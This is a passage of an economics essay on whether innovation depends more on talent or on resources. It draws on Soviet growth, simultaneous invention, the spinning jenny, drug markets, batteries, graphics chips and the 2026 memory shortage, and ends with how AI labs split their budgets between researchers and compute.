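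There is little evidence, however, that defence spending greatly reduced Soviet growth. In one computer model of the Soviet economy, freezing defence spending instead of letting it grow by 4.5% a year added only 0.12 percentage points to annual growth. Ofer suspects that this estimate is too low, and such a model could easily miss the gain from moving the best engineers to civilian work. But military spending grew more slowly from the mid-1970s, and productivity did not recover. Easterly and Fischer (1995), in *The Soviet Economic Decline*, also found only some evidence that defence spending contributed modestly to the decline.

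### Machines without enough workers

In 1970 the economist Martin Weitzman proposed that Soviet growth could have slowed even if innovation had not. Until 1975 the Soviet capital stock doubled every eight or nine years, while the workforce grew much more slowly. If machines cannot easily replace workers, each new round of machines adds less to output. Weitzman estimated the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in Soviet industry at about 0.4, and found that productivity had kept growing by about 2% a year.

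To see how much this number matters, suppose that capital and labour start out equally important and that capital doubles three times while labour stays the same.

| Capital | Output if the elasticity is 1 | Output if the elasticity is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.41 times | 1.30 times |
| 4 times | 2.00 times | 1.47 times |
| 8 times | 2.83 times | 1.54 times |

If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 1, each doubling of capital raises output by 41%. If it is 0.4, the third doubling adds only 5%, and additional capital alone can never raise output beyond 1.59 times its original level. A country in this position can keep giving up consumption to build factories while its output barely grows.

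The choice of elasticity also changes the estimates of past productivity growth. The next table shows calculations by the economist Abram Bergson, reported by Ofer, for the Soviet economy without most services. Bergson assumed that capital earned 12% a year. The middle column excludes the effects of better education, migration from farms, bad weather and a few other influences, to give a closer measure of technological progress.

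| Period | Yearly productivity growth, elasticity of 1 | Technological progress, elasticity of 1 | Yearly productivity growth, elasticity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–60 | 3.6% | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| 1960–70 | 1.8% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| 1970–75 | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

With the lower elasticity, productivity growth starts lower and falls much less, because diminishing returns to capital account for more of the slowdown. Weitzman later accepted that statistics alone could not settle which version was right. His approach also produces some results that are hard to believe, such as a fall in capital's share of income in Soviet industry from 80% in 1950 to 27% in 1978.

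Easterly and Fischer revived Weitzman's explanation with data for 1950 to 1987. They found that, after accounting for investment and education, Soviet growth from 1960 to 1989 was the worst in the world. Japan and South Korea had relied on capital just as heavily, but the Soviet Union had a much lower elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which Easterly and Fischer estimated at 0.37. Bairam (1990), in *Capital-Labour Substitution and Slowdown in Soviet Economic Growth*, had also found an elasticity below 1 and falling.

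In *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited*, Beare (2008) then found a simple error in Easterly and Fischer's equations. They had let the level of productivity jump at the start of each decade, when only its growth rate should have changed. According to Saul, correcting this raised the elasticity to 0.75, with a much larger margin of error, and showed productivity growth falling from 2.9% a year in the 1950s to slightly below zero in the 1980s. In *Reply to Brendan Beare*, Easterly and Fischer (2008) accepted the criticism but still found a low elasticity with a modified model, which also showed a steep decline in productivity growth. When Saul repeated the original estimate with different data for output and labour, the elasticity was 0.69. The true figure is therefore probably below 1, but nobody knows by how much, and innovation probably slowed as well.

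The low elasticity may have resulted from poor innovation. How easily machines replace workers depends on what the machines can do, and good engineers can design machines that need fewer people. Soviet industry kept installing equipment that required many workers after it had run out of workers to operate it. If Japan and South Korea could keep adding capital without such a steep fall in returns, one likely reason is that their new machines were better as well as more numerous.

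### Rockets but not better tractors

The Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit in 1957 and the first person in 1961. According to Ofer, the Soviet government ran such projects directly from the centre. They received staff and materials first, were usually housed in new plants, and bypassed the ordinary planning bureaucracy. The Manhattan Project had similar privileges. Secrecy makes it hard to tell how efficient the Soviet projects were, but they achieved difficult technical goals in an economy that struggled to improve ordinary goods.

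A government can't give every industry priority, because priority for one project means a longer wait for the others. During the war, the Manhattan District had to obtain higher and higher priority ratings, partly because other programmes' ratings were rising too. Only about a quarter of Soviet projects involving major new technology came under direct central control. Ministries and lower authorities ran the rest with ordinary supplies and incentives.

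The space and bomb projects also had a customer waiting for the result. An army that has ordered a missile will use it if it works. Similarly, the American wartime research office had staff whose job was to get its inventions into production. By contrast, hundreds of managers each had to decide to adopt a new tractor engine, and each had good reasons not to.

The effect of research on living standards therefore depends on how much a society spends, how much of that goes to civilian problems, and how many of the results come into use. Suppose one country spends 3% of its output on research, half of it on civilian problems, and 40% of the civilian results come into use. That country spends 0.6% of its output on civilian research that comes into use. Another country spends only 2% of its output on research, but three quarters of that is civilian and 80% of the civilian results come into use,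 so its figure is 1.2%, twice as high.

If the first country cut consumption further to raise its research share to 4%, it would reach only 0.8%. To match the second country, it would need to spend 6% on research, make its researchers twice as productive, or double the share of results that its factories adopt. The last option would require no additional scientists or further cuts in consumption.

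## Historians on whether inventions wait for inventors or for resources

Most inventions are not planned in advance the way a government plans an atomic bomb or a rocket, and historians have long argued about why they appear when and where they do. If able people are scarce, an invention should not appear until the right person works on it. But if there are plenty of them, it should appear soon after its parts and materials exist and someone will pay for it, often in several places at once.

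### Simultaneous invention

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, Scheele and Priestley both discovered oxygen, and four astronomers found sunspots in 1611. Ogburn and Thomas thought that existing knowledge and equipment made some inventions almost unavoidable. "Given the railroad and electric motors," they asked, "is not the electric railroad inevitable?" (quoted in Kelly 2010).

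Robert Merton, a sociologist at Columbia University, went further in 1961. According to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he proposed that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiple, even those that only one person seems to have made. Once a discovery is public, other people have no reason to keep looking for it. This is plausible, but it makes the idea hard to refute, because other people might have been working toward any lone discovery and stopped when it was announced.

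Lemley (2011), a law professor at Stanford, applied the argument to famous inventions in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day. Others had already developed the light bulb when Edison found a better filament for it. He gives several reasons why different people arrive at the same invention: a new demand attracts many inventors, a sudden fall in the price of a component makes old ideas practical, and most inventions are small steps from knowledge that many people share.

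*A Critique of Mark Lemley's "The Myth of the Sole Inventor"* (Howells and Katznelson, 2011) disputes Lemley's facts about Edison, the Wright brothers and James Watt. *Lemley Responds* (2011) maintains that inventors both build on each other's work and race each other. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as the invention. Kelly's *Progression of the Inevitable* cites a history that names 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Edison, but many of the early bulbs were impractical. Edison was not needed to invent a glowing wire in a glass bulb, but he may have been needed to invent a lamp that people would buy.

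Lists of simultaneous inventions also can't show how common they are. Brian Potter, in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, therefore started from a list of about 190 major inventions made between 1800 and 1970 and looked for rival efforts at each. In 105 cases, someone else had made a serious attempt or at least described a mechanism that could plausibly have worked. In 72 cases, or 38%, more than one effort had succeeded or nearly succeeded. That is a large share, but well below Lemley's claim that simultaneous invention happens with almost all significant technologies.

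The figure is much lower for ordinary research. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* puts the chance that someone else will publish the same finding first at about 2% to 3% for a typical scientific project. In structural biology, where nearly every team deposits its results in one database, 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. Only about 0.02% of successful American patent applications led to a formal dispute over who had invented first.

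### Why the number of able people still matters

If Bell had died in childhood, people would probably still have had telephones, from Gray or someone else. But the supply of brilliant people may still matter to progress, because one inventor is easy to replace only if there are others. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, warned against taking these others for granted. Historians usually know who solved a problem but not how many people tried and failed, so nobody can say how many scientists it takes to make a discovery likely.

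If each person working on a problem has an independent 5% chance of solving it within ten years, the chance that at least one of N people succeeds is 1 − 0.95^N.

| People working on the problem | Chance that someone solves it | Chance that two or more solve it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 92% | 72% |
| 49 | 92% | 71% |
| 25 | 72% | 36% |
| 10 | 40% | 9% |

Removing one person from the group of 50 barely changes the chance of a solution, but removing 40 people cuts it by more than half. The number of people therefore matters a great deal, even though no individual is indispensable.

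Merton considered a scientific genius equivalent to many less talented scientists. If one genius is worth ten of the people in the table, a field with the strength of 50 people still has an 87% chance of success after losing one genius. In a field with the strength of 15, the same loss cuts the chance from 54% to 23%.

Merton also argued that if an agency funds only one team per problem to avoid duplication, the hard problems may go unsolved. In the growth formulas, a λ below 1 represents duplicated work. The table shows the same pattern, since going from 25 people to 50 much less than doubles the chance of a solution, though the extra people are still quite useful.

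Failures to invent are mostly missing from the evidence. If ten people work on a problem and none of them solves it, the problem never appears on a list like Ogburn and Thomas's. Historians have rarely counted the attempts at an invention, but for the mechanical reaper Potter reports more than 30 in England and Scotland between 1786 and 1831. We know that the hot-air balloon came centuries late only because someone eventually built one. People who never had the chance to become inventors, like the "lost Einsteins" in the American tax records, leave no unfinished machines for historians to find.

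Clancy estimates that if an abandoned idea has a 2% to 3% chance each year of being published by someone else, there is a 54% to 67% chance that nobody will publish it within 20 years. At 10% a year, which Clancy thinks possible for important ideas, that chance falls to 12%. Promising problems attract more people. In structural biology, the most popular group of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. So the ideas most likely to stay abandoned are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards. CRISPR gene editing may have been one.

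### Whether the spinning jenny paid for itself

Simultaneous invention suggests that conditions matter, but it doesn't show which ones. The largest debate about this concerns Britain's Industrial Revolution. In the mid-eighteenth century, Bengal produced about 85 million pounds of cotton cloth a year without machines, while Britain imported only about 3 million pounds of raw cotton. Yet the machines that transformed cotton spinning came from northern England.

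In *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature* (2007), Robert Allen, an economic historian then at Oxford, explains this by the price of labour. His test case is the spinning jenny, which the weaver James Hargreaves developed in Lancashire in the 1760s. It let one person spin many threads at once by turning a row of spindles from a single wheel. A jenny with 24 spindles cost about 70 shillings, while most spinning wheels cost a shilling or less. Buying a jenny meant spending capital to save labour, which makes sense only where labour is expensive relative to capital.

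By the eighteenth century, wages relative to the cost of capital were as much as two and a half times higher in England than in France. Allen's later book, *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective*, adds cheap energy to the explanation to account for the steam engine and coke-burning blast furnaces. If Allen is right, French and Indian inventors may have been just as clever but had no reason to develop a machine that would have lost money.

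*The Spinning Jenny and the Industrial Revolution* (Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese, 2011) sets out Allen's calculation and its data. In the calculation, a woman spends the equivalent of 100 full days a year at her wheel. A jenny triples what she spins in a day, so she can make the same amount of yarn in 33 days, saving 67. The machine lasts ten years.

| | England | France |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a jenny | 840 pence | 2,800 sous |
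| Daily wage | 6.25 pence | 9 sous |
| Value of the labour saved each year | 417 pence | 600 sous |
| Yearly upkeep | 84 pence | 280 sous |
| Yearly rate of return | 38% | 2.5% |

A spinning jenny cost about 134 days' wages in England and 311 in France. Allen assumes people could earn about 15% on other investments. By that standard, the jenny was well worth buying in England but a poor investment in France.

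Gragnolati and colleagues object that the spinner in this example leaves an expensive machine idle for two thirds of her former working time. If she keeps working 100 days and sells three times as much yarn, the return is 139% in England and 54% in France. This assumes that yarn still sells for what it cost to spin by hand, which would no longer be true once many people had jennies. But the assumption is reasonable for the first buyers, and French spinners were very slow to adopt the machine despite the 54% return. Gragnolati and colleagues conclude that demand for an invention may be necessary but is not enough to produce it.

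The economic historians Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider later challenged Allen's wage figures. They collected records of what hand spinners earned and produced over more than two centuries, and concluded that spinning was badly paid and that its wages had not risen much before the machines arrived. Allen defended his figures in a reply, and Humphries and Schneider answered him. Employers usually paid by the amount spun, so estimates of a spinner's daily wage depend heavily on how much yarn she could spin in a day.

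How much this dispute matters depends on which calculation is right. In Allen's version, the English return falls below 15% if the daily wage was less than about 3.8 pence. If spinners kept their machines busy, as Gragnolati and colleagues assume, the jenny was profitable even at a wage of 1.3 pence a day. But then it would have been profitable in many other places too, and wages would not explain why Lancashire came first.

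### Knowledge and mechanics

Joel Mokyr, an economic historian at Northwestern University, puts more weight on the supply of inventors and their knowledge. His explanation combines useful knowledge, skilled mechanics and a culture in which people expected to improve things. Encyclopaedias described technical processes, and manufacturers met scientists at local societies. Lemley cites him for the related point that simultaneous invention becomes more common as more people gain access to the same knowledge.

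Allen replies that Hargreaves does not fit Mokyr's account, in which the leading improvers were a few thousand people, mostly from the upper classes. Hargreaves was poor and illiterate and, as far as Allen can tell, never mixed with them. His spinning jenny also needed no new science. According to a story that may be untrue, he got the idea from a spinning wheel that had fallen on its side and kept turning. The hard part was getting the dimensions and movements right, which took several years.

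But Hargreaves had built other labour-saving machines before the jenny, and Allen says that many people in England were inventing similar devices. He asks whether a large number of humble inventors might explain why England had so many labour-saving techniques. If so, invention would still have depended on a supply of talent, though not on a scientific elite. A country with the same wages but few people able to build and adjust such machines might not have produced the jenny.

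The timing of the spinning jenny is hard to explain by wages alone. English and French wages, measured against the cost of capital, had been diverging since about 1600, but Hargreaves did not build a jenny until the 1760s. One historian claims to have found spinning machines in Norwich early in the eighteenth century, but none came into wide use. If the incentive was already there, people took a long time to find a design that worked. Allen could answer that the cotton industry had been too small to repay the cost of development.

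Hargreaves also needed money. Robert Peel, a small farmer and cloth merchant, gave him a place to live and later paid for a workshop. Mobs twice destroyed his machines, and he moved to Nottingham, where a joiner became his next backer. The sums were small, and the skills were common enough in Lancashire. The view that talent and resources are complements fits his story better than either Allen's or Mokyr's account does on its own.

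### Langley and the Wright brothers

Samuel Langley spent $50,000 of government money without getting a piloted airplane to fly, while the Wright brothers, who made bicycles, succeeded. This suggests that the size of a budget can matter less than how inventors use it. The Wrights could test a wing shape in their wind tunnel, learn from it if it was bad, and cheaply try another. Langley's failures with full-size aircraft were expensive, and he learned little from each one about other designs that might have worked.

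Much of the research behind the Wrights' aircraft was free to them because other people had already paid for it and published the results. In 1899 they wrote to the Smithsonian Institution, which Langley ran, to ask for everything it had on flight. According to Lemley, they learned about George Cayley's basic layout of wings, body and tail, Otto Lilienthal's gliders and Horatio Phillips's curved wings. Octave Chanute, an experienced engineer, also advised them. Their main contribution was a way to steer by twisting the wings while turning the rudder to keep the aircraft stable.

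The Wrights also needed some resources. They had a workshop and income from a business, and their problem suited small experiments. Physicists on the Manhattan Project had no similarly cheap way to get uranium-235. Comparing one famous success with one famous failure leaves out the many other people with small workshops who tried to fly and failed.

In Lemley's account, the Wrights used a broad patent to hold back rivals such as Glenn Curtiss, whose aircraft soon surpassed theirs. The resulting lawsuits ended only during the First World War, when the US government made the companies share their patents. If Lemley is right, this change in the rules sped up progress without new inventors or more research spending. Lemley's critics, however, dispute his account of the Wrights, among other cases.

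### What history can test

Kelly, who believes that the broad course of technology is inevitable, admits that convincing proof would require running history more than once. Historians of the Industrial Revolution have the same difficulty. Britain differed from France in its wages, coal, laws, science and customs, and there is only one Industrial Revolution to study. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts suggested in 1977 that Britain's lead may have been partly luck. If France had been nearly as likely to produce the spinning jenny, historians looking for a decisive British advantage could wrongly conclude that Britain had one.

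A single case can refute a general claim. Hargreaves's success, for example, shows that an inventor did not need a scientific education. Cases can also explain particular outcomes, such as why a machine was profitable in one place and not in another. But they can't show how much faster spinning would have advanced with 10% more mechanics or 10% more capital, because no historian has enough comparable countries to separate the two effects.

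Political conflict has occasionally split scientists into nearly separate groups whose work can be compared. Clancy describes how the First World War cut scientists off from colleagues on the other side. Citations to enemy papers fell by 85% relative to their earlier share, and the two sides' research topics moved steadily apart until the war ended. If the next discoveries had been obvious to everyone, the two groups should have kept finding much the same things.

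The Cold War divided mathematicians for much longer. Andrey Kolmogorov built a school in Moscow that attracted gifted students such as Vladimir Arnold, and American mathematicians did far less in the fields these two developed than their numbers would suggest. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician then at Harvard, had been stuck on one problem for 20 years when contact with Soviet colleagues introduced him to a large body of relevant work. Mathematics needs little equipment, so a shortage of laboratories can't explain the gap. Yet when Soviet ideas became available, the total number of papers and the citations they received changed little. Clancy suggests that the most important results had either already reached the other side or been found independently on both.

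## Market evidence on whether consumer goods starve research or pay for it

The spinning jenny was worth building because so many people bought cotton cloth. If Britain had held down spending on clothes to free money for science, Hargreaves would have had less reason to invent the jenny. Consumer goods use materials and labour that laboratories could have had, but their buyers also pay for research and give inventors a reason to do it.

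Giving up a consumer good speeds up research only if the good uses something research needs, such as chips, engineers or electricity, and those resources then reach a laboratory. Fewer haircuts would free hairdressers, but they couldn't quickly retrain to design microscopes. Fewer laptops would help only slightly more, because a data centre could use the memory but not parts such as the keyboard and hinges. Sharma (2026) reports in *How AI boom is exhausting memory supply, sending RAM prices soaring* that memory made up about 20% of the cost of a laptop's hardware in early 2026, or about $100 if the hardware cost $500. Over decades, it is easier to free labour that research can use, because young people can train for different work.

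Money not spent on consumer goods can also go to things other than research. A household that does without a laptop may spend more on holidays, or save the money in a bank that lends it to a house builder. Soviet planners held down consumption for decades and put most of the freed resources into factories and weapons.

### Whether demand governs invention

The economist Jacob Schmookler made the classic case that buyers drive invention. In *Changes in Industry and in the State of Knowledge*, Schmookler (1962) presented early results from a study of American patents between 1836 and 1957 in railways, farming, paper making and oil refining. In his 1966 book, *Invention and Economic Growth*, he argued that people invent mainly for gain and that "the amount of invention is governed by the extent of the market". Inventors patented more railway equipment when railways bought more of it, and the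 patents tended to follow the purchases. If new inventions had been causing the purchases, the patents should have come first.

In *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention*, Scherer later repeated the comparison across industries, using patents from 443 American corporations sorted by the industry that would use each invention. The link between an industry's investment and the number of inventions made for it was weaker than Schmookler had found in a smaller set of industries, but still substantial.

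These studies mostly measured what companies spent on equipment, which is investment, not consumption. A railway buys locomotives because it expects passengers and freight, so its spending may still depend on consumers. But laboratories buy equipment too. If a society moved money from cars to research, inventors would have a smaller market for better cars and a larger one for better microscopes.

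In *The influence of market demand upon innovation* (1979), Mowery and Rosenberg reviewed studies that had concluded that demand dominates innovation. They objected that many of these studies had counted any need that an innovation met as demand, rather than measuring how much people would buy at a given price. People have endless needs, and every successful innovation meets one, so studies of successes would find a need whatever had caused the innovation. People wanted a cure for infected wounds for centuries before penicillin, so that need can't explain why it arrived in the 1940s rather than the 1840s, a matter that depended on what scientists knew. Mowery and Rosenberg concluded that demand and knowledge both matter and affect each other. Kline and Rosenberg later similarly argued in *An Overview of Innovation* that innovation requires close coordination of technical knowledge with good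 judgement of the market.

The criticism weakens Schmookler's findings less because he used records of actual purchases. But improving locomotives also increases their sales, so some of the correlation could still come from inventions raising sales.

### Market size and new drugs

To find out whether a bigger market causes more invention, researchers need a market that grew for reasons other than better products. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, used the ageing of the American baby boom. As this large generation moved into middle age, the market for drugs middle-aged people take grew and the market for drugs young people take shrank, regardless of progress in drug research.

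Acemoglu and Linn sorted prescription drugs into 33 categories and used a household survey from the late 1990s to calculate what share of its income each age group spent on each category. They then multiplied those shares by each age group's total income in earlier years and added up the results to get the potential market. Suppose people aged 30 to 60 spend 1% of their income on a type of drug and everyone else spends 0.2%. If each group earns $1,000 billion, the potential market is $12 billion. If the middle-aged group's income rises to $1,200 billion, the market grows by 17% to $14 billion. They kept the spending shares fixed over time, so a very good new drug could not enlarge its own market in their figures.

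The study compared the potential market for each category of drug with approvals in that category between 1970 and 2000. When a category's potential market grew by 1%, the number of new non-generic drugs rose by about 4%. The number of drugs with an active ingredient new to the United States, a better measure of major innovation, rose by 4% to 6%.

These effects are smaller than they look. Acemoglu and Linn also found, in other data, that 1% growth in the potential market went with about 4% growth in the actual market, so a 1% rise in actual sales brought roughly 1% more new drugs. They add that the extra drugs may be less useful than the others. Firms were also probably responding to population changes 10 to 20 years in advance, since development takes 10 to 15 years and approvals tracked the size of the market at the time of approval or five years afterward.

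This is good evidence that buyers influence what researchers work on, but much weaker evidence that buyers increase the total amount of research, because Acemoglu and Linn compared drug categories with each other and removed any change that affected all of them at once. If companies moved chemists from antibiotics, which young people use most, to antivirals, which people aged 30 to 60 use most, the study would show a strong effect even though the number of chemists had not grown.

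Markets also direct research towards people who can pay. Acemoglu and Linn mention the economist Michael Kremer's argument that malaria gets too little research because most of its victims are poor. But a society can create a market for research results without waiting for households to want them. Amy Finkelstein, whose work they also cite, found that companies ran more clinical trials of vaccines after government decisions made the vaccines more profitable. One was the 1993 decision that Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, would pay for flu vaccination.

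### Learning curves

Buyers may also speed up progress by giving manufacturers practice. In many industries, cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. Economists call this a learning curve. If the fall is 20% per doubling, the cost after n doublings is

starting cost × 0.8ⁿ

Suppose a factory has made 10 million batteries at a current cost of $100 each, and consumers buy 10 million more every year. After three years the total is 40 million, which is two doublings, and a battery costs $64. If the government had taxed batteries to pay for research and the tax had halved sales, the total would be 25 million and a battery would cost about $74. Laboratories that use batteries would pay more for them too.

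The calculation assumes that production causes the fall in cost. But scientists might instead be finding ways to cut the cost by 20% every two years, however many batteries people buy. If total production also doubled every two years, the data would show an exact 20% learning curve, and a government that relied on it would subsidize sales instead of funding the research that lowered the cost.

### Lithium-ion batteries

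Lithium-ion batteries went on sale in 1991, at first mainly for portable electronics. *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline* (Ziegler and Trancik, 2021) found that prices fell by about 20% for each doubling of the total market. At that rate, the 97% fall in price since 1991 would take nearly 16 doublings. But this pattern can't show how much of the fall was due to sales and how much to research done at the same time.

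Ziegler, Song and Trancik (2021), in *Determinants of lithium-ion battery technology cost decline*, estimated how much different changes contributed to the fall in the cost of battery cells. Using about 280 sources, they compared cells of the same standard size from the late 1990s and the early 2010s. They calculated the cost per kilowatt-hour of storage from the price and quantity of each material, the amount of charge a cell holds, manufacturing waste and factory size. That cost fell from about $810 to $210. Fitting more charge into the same cell accounted for 38% of the fall, and cheaper materials for the positive electrode accounted for 18%.

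Then they judged what had brought about each change.

| Source of the change | Share of the fall in cost | Dollars per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 54% | about $320 |
| Larger factories and bulk buying | about 30% | about $180 |
| Learning from routine production | 2% | about $12 |
| Other causes, such as metal prices | 14% | about $84 |

Some of these judgements are arbitrary. For example, Ziegler and colleagues split the fall in the price of the main electrode materials equally between research, scale and other causes, because they couldn't tell which was responsible. When they tried extreme alternatives, research nearly always remained the largest contributor, and scale was usually second. The 2% for learning is low partly because they defined learning narrowly and counted work on pilot production lines as research. Even so, the result makes it hard to believe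 that practice in ordinary factories drove most of the improvement.

The 30% that came from scale may understate what consumers contributed. Ziegler and colleagues combined public and private research, and companies paid for much of the private part because they expected to sell batteries for phones, laptops and cameras. This commercial research did more than make final refinements, since most of the cost reduction still came from research in the two decades after the batteries went on sale, as an article from MIT emphasises. Governments also funded battery research from the early 1990s, and might have funded more if there had been no consumer market. It would have been harder for them to replace consumers' role in the growth of factories, because the typical plant's output rose from 27 million to 120 million cells a year and those cells needed buyers.

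### Graphics chips

The graphics chip is probably the strongest example of a consumer good helping research. To draw a video game in high definition, a computer must calculate the colours of about two million pixels, often 60 times a second. The calculations are simple and mostly independent, so graphics chips do thousands of them at once. Training a neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI, also consists largely of simple multiplications that a chip can do in parallel.

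In 2007 the chipmaker Nvidia released CUDA, software that made it much easier to use its graphics chips for calculations other than graphics. Five years later Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto trained a neural network to recognise objects in photographs. They trained it for five to six days on two Nvidia gaming cards, which had gone on sale at about $500 each. The network won an international competition with an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, and led many researchers to take up neural networks. The three researchers expected better results simply from faster graphics chips and larger sets of photographs.

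No single laboratory could have paid to develop such a chip. Suppose development costs $500 million. If 20 million gamers share that cost, each pays $25. If 1,000 laboratories were the only buyers, each would have to pay $500,000, before manufacturing costs. The gamers' purchases brought the price down to one a university could easily afford.

Buyers of gaming cards also paid for research directly. In the year to January 2012, Nvidia spent about $1 billion of its $4 billion revenue on research. At that rate, less than $125 of the price of a $500 card went to research, because retailers and card makers took a share. Giving the whole $500 to a laboratory would have paid for at least four times as much research. The case for the gaming card therefore depends on how many people shared its development cost and on what the chip turned out to be useful for. Very few consumer goods support research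 this much, and a society could cut back on most of what it buys without losing anything comparable to the graphics chip.

It is also an example people chose because it turned out well. Nobody in the 1990s bought a graphics card to advance AI, and we hear little about the consumer technologies that never helped a scientist. If gamers had not paid for parallel chips, governments might have, though probably later and at a much higher price. Using the chips for AI also took ingenuity. Researchers had worked out the main methods for training neural networks by the 1980s, but somebody still had to see that graphics cards suited these methods and write the programs. Cheap hardware made good ideas more valuable, as we would expect if intelligence and resources are complements.

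### The memory shortage of 2026

Consumers helped pay for the chips that made modern AI possible, but they now compete with AI for chips. The competition is most direct in memory. AI processors use a fast kind called high-bandwidth memory. Micron, one of the three main manufacturers, told reporters that making one bit of it takes as much production capacity as making about three bits of ordinary memory. Nvidia's Rubin processor can carry 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory. Making that much takes enough capacity to produce about 864 gigabytes of ordinary memory, which would supply about 108 phones with 8 gigabytes each. The market research firm IDC (2025) called this a zero-sum game, in which every silicon wafer that goes to an AI processor is one that phones and laptops don't get.

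Supply agreements and firm AI orders now take up about half of the available memory capacity, according to IDC's December forecast, as summarised in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (Gangwar, 2026). The next table shows the forecast for phones, with more exact figures from Mediasat's *IDC* (2026). The average price for 2025 and the spending for 2025 and 2026 are calculated from IDC's other numbers.

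| Year | Phones shipped | Average price | Total spending on phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.27 billion | about $455 | about $578 billion |
| 2026 | 1.09 billion | $586 | about $639 billion |
| 2027 | 0.95 billion | $682 | $650 billion |

In 2026 the average phone price rises by about 29% and shipments fall by 14%, so people spend about 10% more on phones in total. Household spending alone would therefore show no shift from phones to AI, although the memory has clearly moved. It moved because data centres outbid phone makers for it, not because households freed any money for research.

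The poorest buyers lose the most. Bez Kabli's *IDC cuts 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by 105 million* (2026) reports that shipments of phones under $200 will fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. That drop is larger than the fall in the whole market, so shipments of more expensive phones rise from about 737 million to 773 million. Some of these are probably cheap models whose price has gone above $200. Selling fewer cheap phones also raises the average price, even before manufacturers raise the price of any model. IDC expects shipments in 2027 to fall by 20% in the Middle East and Africa but only 3% in the United States.

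The forecasts vary a good deal. In August, Popal, Jeronimo and Reith (2026), in *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*, expected a larger fall for the year than IDC does now. A rival firm, Counterpoint, expects shipments to fall by 6% in 2027, about half of IDC's figure. But the shortage has already begun. IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that manufacturers shipped 22% fewer phones in the third quarter than a year earlier.

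Higher prices have not yet produced much more memory. In December 2025 IDC expected supply to grow by only 16% or 17% in 2026, depending on the type of memory. Memory makers' revenue is set to grow four- to fivefold in the same year. If both figures are right, the average price per unit will be 3.4 to 4.3 times its 2025 level, partly because of a shift to more expensive kinds. Most of the extra money is going into higher prices for much the same quantity of memory, as extra defence spending once went into higher pay for much the same number of American physicists.

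Some of the scarcity is deliberate. IDC (2026) describes supply as more controlled than constrained, because manufacturers remember earlier gluts and are limiting their output. The Week's *RAMageddon is ravaging the tech industry* reports that three companies control about 95% of the market for the main type of memory and consider it safer and more profitable to build slowly. Micron's new factory in Idaho will open in mid-2027 and produce little before 2028. IDC expects relief in the second half of 2028 at the earliest, and new capacity will go to AI and servers first.

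The memory shortage is also causing problems for laboratories with small budgets, which already had trouble getting powerful computers, according to a report in *Nature* cited by The Week. Some researchers are responding by developing algorithms that need less memory. This is a small example of thinking substituting for equipment, but it presumably takes time from other work they had planned.

### How much AI hardware serves research

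The sums involved are large enough to matter for research as a whole. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $220 billion, $205 billion, $170 billion and $145 billion for the year. The total is $740 billion, about three quarters of what the United States spent on research in 2024. It equals 3.3% of American household consumption, though the companies build in many countries and some of the money goes to things like Amazon's warehouses.

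Very little of this spending has to serve research. The companies buy the hardware to run chatbots, write software for businesses, choose advertisements and rent out computing power, as well as to develop new models. IDC finds that running AI models for users now needs as much memory as training them, particularly as businesses move from trials to everyday use. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI still used most of its compute for research and training in 2024, but the number of paying customers has grown greatly since then. The four large companies don't publish how much of their spending goes to each use.

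If a quarter of the $740 billion supported research, that would be $185 billion, close to the roughly $200 billion the US government spends on research each year. A tenth would be $74 billion. Even that is a lot of research equipment, but much of it would be used to develop the next AI product rather than to study, say, cancer biology. Someone in Nairobi who can't afford a phone this year is mostly going without so that other people can have chatbots and office software.

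The line between serving customers and doing research is blurry. The same processor can answer customers' questions and run experiments, so AI companies could move hardware into research much faster than a car factory could switch to making microscopes. And when a biologist pays for an AI model to analyse her data, AI companies' accounts list her as a customer, although she is doing research. Customers also pay for part of the hardware that AI researchers use, as gamers once did. If customers stopped buying, memory would become cheaper for university laboratories, but AI companies would have less money to spend on experiments.

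## Observations of AI research, where thinking is becoming cheap

An AI company can use its research processors to run experiments, such as training a small model by a new method, or to run AI agents, which are programs that write code and analyse results with little supervision. These agents have made AI research the first field in which cognitive labour is abundant while the main piece of equipment, compute, is still expensive. It is therefore the best place to see how much progress speeds up when cognitive labour becomes abundant. The agents also need compute, so running them leaves less for experiments.

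### How AI companies divided money between people and compute

Before AI agents could do much research, economists could only study how AI companies split their budgets. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI does research that improves AI, the improved AI does still more research, and progress keeps accelerating.

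Their method relies on changes in prices. When compute becomes cheaper relative to pay, a company buys more compute per researcher, and how much more depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma):

compute per researcher ∝ (pay ÷ price of compute)^σ

Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to pay. If σ is 0, the company keeps the same compute per researcher and spends a tenth as much on it relative to salaries. If σ is 1, it buys ten times as much compute per researcher and the split of the budget stays the same. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which would make compute and researchers strong substitutes. At that value, the company buys 380 times as much compute per researcher, and its spending on compute rises 38-fold relative to salaries.

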